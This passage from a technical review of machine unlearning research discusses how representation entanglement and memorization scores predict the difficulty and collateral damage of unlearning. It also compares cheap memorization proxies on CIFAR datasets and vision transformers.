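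*Unmerge* (2026) may help explain how SalUn can mislabel forget images without affecting their neighbours. A network retrained without the forget images places them among the classes it was trained on, so the forget and retain embeddings mix. In tests on CIFAR-100, SalUn and Random-label lowered forget accuracy but left the two groups of embeddings clearly separable, although one of the distance measures favoured SalUn. If a network still separates the forget images from the rest, it can mislabel them without changing how it labels the others.

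This also complicates using entanglement to measure success. Tang and Khanna count lower entanglement after unlearning as a benefit of sharpness-aware training. But by the reasoning in *Unmerge*, a network that has truly forgotten should show the mixing that retraining produces.

### A controlled test in language models

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) objects that Zhao's experiment varied the data and kept the model fixed, so other differences between the forget sets could explain the results. The paper instead varies the model and keeps the data and the unlearning methods fixed.

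They trained six language models of 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Articles on biology, 3.7% of the text, formed the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an "adjacent" group, which the models trained on but the unlearning methods never used. The remaining articles formed the retain set.

To separate biology from everything else, they used a technique called selective gradient masking. In each layer, they reserved the weights of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. Training on biology articles updated only these weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, the model trained with the reserved weights switched off. The whole model trained on the remaining articles as usual. The six models used this technique for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%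 and 100% of training, respectively.

The team then compared the models' representations of biology with those of the retain articles, using ES, maximum mean discrepancy and a third distance. By all three measures, the domains moved apart as masking increased. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the models are closer to two clusters than to an evenly spaced scale. The distance between the retain and adjacent articles should not have changed, but it also grew, by a quarter to a third as much.

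The team then applied three unlearning methods to each model. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology text, mainly where the model is confident, and lowers it on retain text. Weight divergence regularization trains on retain text while pushing the weights away from their starting values. RMU steers the model's internal activations on biology text towards random directions and holds them in place on other text. The team ran several settings of each method with five random seeds and compared how much retain loss had risen once forget loss had risen by 0.4.

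| Method | Retain cost in the most separated models, relative to no masking | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times lower | none |
| RMU | about 4 times lower | the 20% model does as well as the separated ones |
| Weight divergence regularization | about 1.3 times lower | error ranges overlap |

RMU does so little damage in any model that its fourfold difference is small in absolute terms. On the adjacent articles, which no method tried to protect, gradient ascent again did about a quarter as much damage in the separated models. Weight divergence gave the same order of models, though with overlapping errors, and RMU gave no clear order.

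This is better evidence for the original hypothesis than the image experiments, because it measures collateral damage directly and uses the same forget set for all the models. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, since a different training procedure may alter other properties of a model. For example, masking confines knowledge of biology to a small group of weights, which might make it easier to remove even if its representation overlapped with others. The experiment cannot separate the effect of location from that of entanglement, because there is only one trained model at each level of masking and the six models fall into two clusters. It also concerns a whole topic, so it provides little evidence about scattered individual examples like those in Zhao's forget sets.

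### Other meanings of entanglement

Some results that seem to support Zhao's finding measure something else. For example, in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025, revised 2026) study links among the facts to be forgotten, without considering a retain set. They built graphs of people, places and events that appear together in the Harry Potter books or in Wikipedia articles on US senators. They give a prompt a higher score if it mentions more entities close to the central figures in the graph.

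Before unlearning, language models recalled facts more often for prompts with higher scores, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Unlearning by training the models to give generic answers weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs reversed it in all eight combinations of model and subject, to between −0.14 and −0.25. Denser connections were therefore associated with more leakage under the first method and more forgetting under the second.

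Shah and colleagues also rewrote prompts to name more entities, and recall changed in the direction each correlation predicted, which they take as evidence that the correlations are causal. But the rewriting changes only the prompt, not the model's knowledge, and the extra names could act as hints in one model and trigger suppression in the other.

For image generators, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, define entanglement as the share $\kappa$ of a concept's region in activation space that other concepts also occupy. They derive a lower bound on collateral damage:

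$$\gamma \geq \kappa \, \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{L}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average shift in the model's activations for other concepts, $\varepsilon$ is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the erased concept, and $L$ limits how fast the output can change with the activations. The proof needs an extra regularity assumption because the share of "horse" that overlaps with other concepts can differ from the share of other prompts that fall inside "horse".

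None of the 13 methods tested averaged both over 90% on erasure and over 80% on preserving related concepts. STEREO, the most aggressive, preserved 32% of related concepts when erasing "castle" (estimated $\kappa$ of 0.27) and 2% when erasing "dog" (0.89). The effect of $\kappa$ was much weaker across five other concepts, where preservation, averaged over four methods, fell only from 65% to 59% as $\kappa$ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The goal also differs from Zhao's, since these methods are meant to stop the model from ever drawing the concept, not to match a retrained model.

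*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes an algorithm to reduce the damage unlearning does to retain examples closely related to the forget set. It first raises the loss on the forget set while protecting less related retain examples, then repairs the damage to the closely related ones.

How much of the damage is unavoidable depends on the method. In *SCOPE*, Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026) study removing whole classes by deleting directions from the embedding. They prove that any method that applies the same linear deletion to every input must disturb the retained classes, by an amount that depends on how much the deleted directions overlap with those the classifier uses for the retained classes. A method can avoid this limit by first checking whether an input looks like a forgotten class and applying the deletion only if it does. In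 the ideal case, where the check never errs, this does not disturb the retained classes at all, however entangled the representations are.

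## Cheap estimates of memorization and how the work was received

A measure of difficulty can help someone choose an unlearning method only if it is available before unlearning starts. The entanglement score is quick to compute beforehand, because it needs just one pass of the training images through the original model. The exact memorization score is also available beforehand, but computing it takes hundreds or thousands of times as long as the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. Several measurements called memorization proxies are faster to compute and rank images in much the same order as the exact score, and images they rank as more memorized are also harder to unlearn. It is less clear which proxy is best, because the published comparisons use a different forget set for each one.

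### What the exact scores cost

Leaving out one image at a time would mean 45,000 training runs for CIFAR-10. Researchers instead train many models on different subsets of the data, then compare the models that saw a given image with those that did not. Zhao and Triantafillou (2024), in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, list the computing time of each proxy in seconds and as a percentage of the time for exact scores, so the total follows by division. The slowest proxy gives the most precise result:

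$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \frac{844 \text{ s}}{0.00209} \approx 404{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 4.7 \text{ days}$$

$$\text{CIFAR-100: } \frac{15{,}143 \text{ s}}{0.00074} \approx 20.5 \text{ million s} \approx 237 \text{ days}$$

Retraining once takes about 7 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 hours on CIFAR-100. Computing the exact scores therefore takes as long as roughly 940 retrainings on CIFAR-10 and 3,300 on CIFAR-100.

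The team probably didn't spend those 237 days computing memorization scores. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou, 2026) uses CIFAR-100 scores for ResNet-50 from a set that Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang published in 2020, and its correlations for that network are identical to the 2024 ones. Someone with a new dataset would have no published scores to use.

They computed the CIFAR-10 scores themselves, using ResNet-18 networks trained with a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size of the networks they later unlearned. If the NeurIPS paper used the same scores, the scores apply to slightly different networks from the ones it tested. That could be one reason its retrained CIFAR-10 model got more of the middle-memorization images right than the scores predicted.

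### How each proxy works

Four of the proxies record how a network learns an image over the course of training. The simplest is confidence, which the NeurIPS paper calls the C-proxy. After each of the $E$ passes through the data, or epochs, one notes the probability $P_e$ that the network gives to the image's own label, and then averages:

$$\text{conf}(x_i, y_i) = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{e=1}^{E} P_e(y_i \mid x_i)$$

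In 30 epochs of training, a network may give the label of an ordinary cat image a probability of 0.9 from the third epoch on, for an average above 0.8. If it gives a mislabelled cat image's label a low probability until the last ten epochs, the average for that image is about 0.3. Low average confidence therefore indicates strong memorization.

Maximum confidence averages the highest probability given to any class, whether or not that class is the label, so it cannot distinguish an image the network got right early from one it misclassified with high confidence. Entropy measures how widely the network spreads probability over the classes. The team leaves out the usual minus sign, so high values mean a concentrated prediction, as with the other three. Binary accuracy is the share of epochs in which the network's top answer matches the label. With 30 epochs it can take only 31 values, so many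 images tie, which may be why it has the weakest correlation of the four on CIFAR-10.

Holdout retraining starts from the finished model. One trains it further on images it has never seen (the team used the test set) and checks how much its predictions on the original training images change. If $p_y$ and $q_y$ are the probabilities of class $y$ before and after, the proxy is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

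$$\text{HR}(x) = \sum_y (p_y - q_y) \log \frac{p_y}{q_y}$$

A large change suggests an unusual image, whose prediction had little support from the rest of the data.

Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss bends with small changes to an image, averaged over training. A network tends to be more sensitive to these changes when it has memorized the image.

The next table gives Spearman correlations with the exact score. These compare only the order of the images, so 1 would mean the same order and −1 the exact reverse. The times exclude training the original model.

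| Proxy | Correlation, CIFAR-10 | Correlation, CIFAR-100 | Time, CIFAR-10 | Time, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | −0.80 | −0.91 | 73 s | 509 s |
| Maximum confidence | −0.76 | −0.87 | 84 s | 549 s |
| Entropy | −0.75 | −0.80 | 116 s | 734 s |
| Binary accuracy | −0.71 | −0.89 | 72 s | 441 s |
| Holdout retraining | 0.67 | 0.62 | 69 s | 209 s |
| Loss curvature | 0.69 | 0.70 | 844 s | 15,143 s |

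Confidence tracks the exact memorization score best on both datasets. Computing loss curvature takes about twice as long as retraining, so it makes little sense for a single deletion request.

Only holdout retraining works on a finished model with no record of its training. The other five need measurements from every epoch, or saved copies of the network from which to compute them. An owner who kept neither would have to train the model again, and could instead use that run to retrain without the forget set. Training again for the measurements would be worthwhile only if they could be used for many later unlearning requests.

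### Do the proxies predict difficulty?

In the NeurIPS paper, Zhao's team repeated its memorization experiment with confidence in place of the exact score. Forget sets with lower confidence were again harder to unlearn. The team found the same pattern on Tiny-ImageNet with both ResNet-18 and VGG-16, which extends the finding to a third dataset and another network design. But it had no exact scores for Tiny-ImageNet, so nobody knows how closely confidence tracks memorization there.

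Zhao and Triantafillou judged the proxies mainly by how well they worked inside RUM, the NeurIPS paper's procedure for unlearning groups of images with low, middle and high memorization one after another. RUM can use a different method for each group, but these tests used the same one for all three. Each group had 1,000 images.

With each of the three proxies they tried (confidence, binary accuracy and holdout retraining), RUM scored a higher ToW than unlearning all 3,000 images at once, for all four methods on all three datasets. Splitting the same images into random groups always scored lower than not splitting them, so the gain comes from sorting the images by proxy value. The figures below are gains in ToW, averaged over Fine-tune, L1-sparse, NegGrad+ and SalUn. The first row uses the NeurIPS paper's results.

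| Sorted by | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.107 | 0.060 |
| Confidence | 0.130 | 0.063 |
| Binary accuracy | 0.085 | 0.070 |
| Holdout retraining | 0.114 | 0.087 |

The proxies do about as well as the exact score, even holdout retraining, which correlates with it only weakly. RUM may not need an accurate ranking, because it only has to distinguish 1,000 images at each extreme from 1,000 in the middle. The correlation also depends on the order of tens of thousands of images that the network has barely memorized.

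Sorting also takes time. On CIFAR-10, NegGrad+ inside RUM takes 376 seconds and computing confidence takes another 73. The total of 449 seconds is longer than the 427 seconds needed to retrain. The case for proxies is much better on CIFAR-100, where the same two steps take about 21 minutes and retraining takes 104 minutes.

### Why the proxies are hard to compare

Zhao and Triantafillou report that holdout retraining beats the other proxies on CIFAR-10 and usually beats the exact score too. They suggest it has an advantage because it uses the test images as well as the training images. But each proxy chose its own forget set. After retraining, the network got 50.4% of the set chosen by confidence right and 62.9% of the set chosen by holdout retraining. Leaving the original network unchanged would therefore have scored a ToW of about 0.50 on the first set and 0.63 on the second.

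One way to adjust for this head start is to divide each method's gain in ToW over doing nothing by the gain needed to reach a perfect score.

| Method inside RUM, CIFAR-10 | ToW, confidence | ToW, holdout | Share closed, confidence | Share closed, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 0.919 | 0.920 | 84% | 78% |
| L1-sparse | 0.907 | 0.920 | 81% | 78% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.880 | 0.901 | 76% | 73% |
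| SalUn | 0.859 | 0.956 | 72% | 88% |

Holdout retraining has the higher ToW in every row, but after the adjustment it leads only for SalUn. For the other three methods, the differences are small compared with the error ranges, so neither proxy has a clear advantage. A fair test would split the same forget set by each proxy.

In the 2024 paper, the team also ran a test that bears on the memorization finding. They unlearned 3,000 images from a CIFAR-10 network five times in a row, each time recomputing the holdout proxy and choosing new low, middle and high groups. When NegGrad+ unlearned each set all at once, its ToW rose from 0.771 at the first step to 0.890 at the fifth. Zhao and Triantafillou suggest that earlier steps had removed the most memorized images, which made unlearning easier.

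Their evidence for this is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every image has the same proxy value and approaches 1 when a few images account for nearly all of the total. On CIFAR-10 it fell only from 0.788 to 0.723. On Tiny-ImageNet it fell much further, from 0.629 to 0.403, yet ToW did not improve. It stayed near 0.72 for four steps and then dropped to 0.668. If losing the most memorized images made unlearning easier, Tiny-ImageNet should have shown the larger improvement.

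### Vision transformers

All the networks in the NeurIPS paper are convolutional, which means they build up a picture from small neighbouring regions. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou tested three kinds: ViT, which relates all patches to each other; Swin, which works mostly within local windows; and DINOv2, which learned its features without labels. They started all three from weights learned on other images, then trained them on the CIFAR data.

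The proxies carried over, with some loss for holdout retraining.

| Proxy | ViT, CIFAR-10 | Swin, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | Swin, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | −0.79 | −0.88 | −0.85 | −0.90 |
| Maximum confidence | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.80 | −0.86 |
| Entropy | −0.78 | −0.85 | −0.77 | −0.82 |
| Binary accuracy | −0.63 | −0.79 | −0.69 | −0.78 |
| Holdout retraining | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

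Pretraining left much less to unlearn on CIFAR-10. For forget sets chosen by confidence, the retrained ViT classified 94.1% of the images correctly and the retrained Swin 91.9%, compared with 50.4% for ResNet-18. Even without unlearning, ViT and Swin had ToW scores of 0.940 and 0.915. This fits the memorization account, since a network with good general features relies less on memorizing individual images. The advantage mostly disappeared on CIFAR-100, where the retrained ViT and Swin classified 69–70% correctly, compared with 64.3% for ResNet-50.

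On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ inside RUM scored higher with holdout retraining than with confidence on all three transformers: 0.931 against 0.844 on ViT, 0.975 against 0.867 on Swin, and 0.937 against 0.878 on DINOv2. A higher starting score cannot explain these gaps, because scores without any unlearning were about the same on both forget sets.

The way the proxy selects images might explain it. Holdout retraining gives high scores to images whose predictions change easily with further training, which is how NegGrad+ unlearns. The results on ViT are consistent with this. With the same settings for both forget sets, NegGrad+ lowered accuracy on the holdout set to 72.7%, close to the retrained model's 68.8%. On the confidence set it lowered accuracy only to 82.2%, far above the retrained model's 69.3%. The better score may therefore come from a forget set that suits NegGrad+ rather than from a better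 measure of memorization.

The benchmark also reports that NegGrad+ with holdout retraining works better on Swin than on ResNet-50, with scores of 0.975 and 0.866. However, Zhao and Triantafillou gave 0.966 for what appears to be the same ResNet-50 experiment, and the accuracies they list support the higher figure, which would leave almost no difference between the two models.

The transformer results are also relevant to an earlier finding, that relabelling methods did best on the most memorized CIFAR-10 images but not on those of CIFAR-100. Zhao and Triantafillou attribute SalUn's weakness on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet to data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of training images), which they used on those datasets but not on CIFAR-10. They think augmentation makes a network more resistant to noisy labels. But the ViT was trained on CIFAR-100 with the same kinds of augmentation,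 and SalUn reached a ToW of 0.923 on its confidence set. Augmentation alone therefore does not stop SalUn from matching the retrained model's accuracy. Its ToW-MIA was only 0.602, because the membership attack labelled 81% of the forget set as unseen, compared with 43% after retraining.

### Publication and later use

Zhao's team released the first version of its paper in June 2024, and NeurIPS accepted the work as a poster. The first version covered only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and named cheap proxies as a task for future work. A revision in October added the following:

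- entanglement results for SCRUB
- Tiny-ImageNet with two networks
- the C-proxy
- ToW-MIA
- the count of images on which the unlearned and retrained models disagree

The new datasets broadened the evidence, but the revision did not settle how entanglement and memorization interact. The June version had left that question to future work.

Tang and Khanna have since used a variant of the paper's ToW measure, and Wybitul and colleagues have used its ES measure. RUM has become the default setting in the team's own work, and Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou run most of their transformer experiments with it. On CIFAR-100, they compared RUM with unlearning in one step for four methods on three transformers. ToW was higher with RUM in all 12 cases, by 0.02 to 0.12. Unlike the 2024 experiments, this comparison did not include random groups, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from sorting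 and how much from unlearning in three steps.
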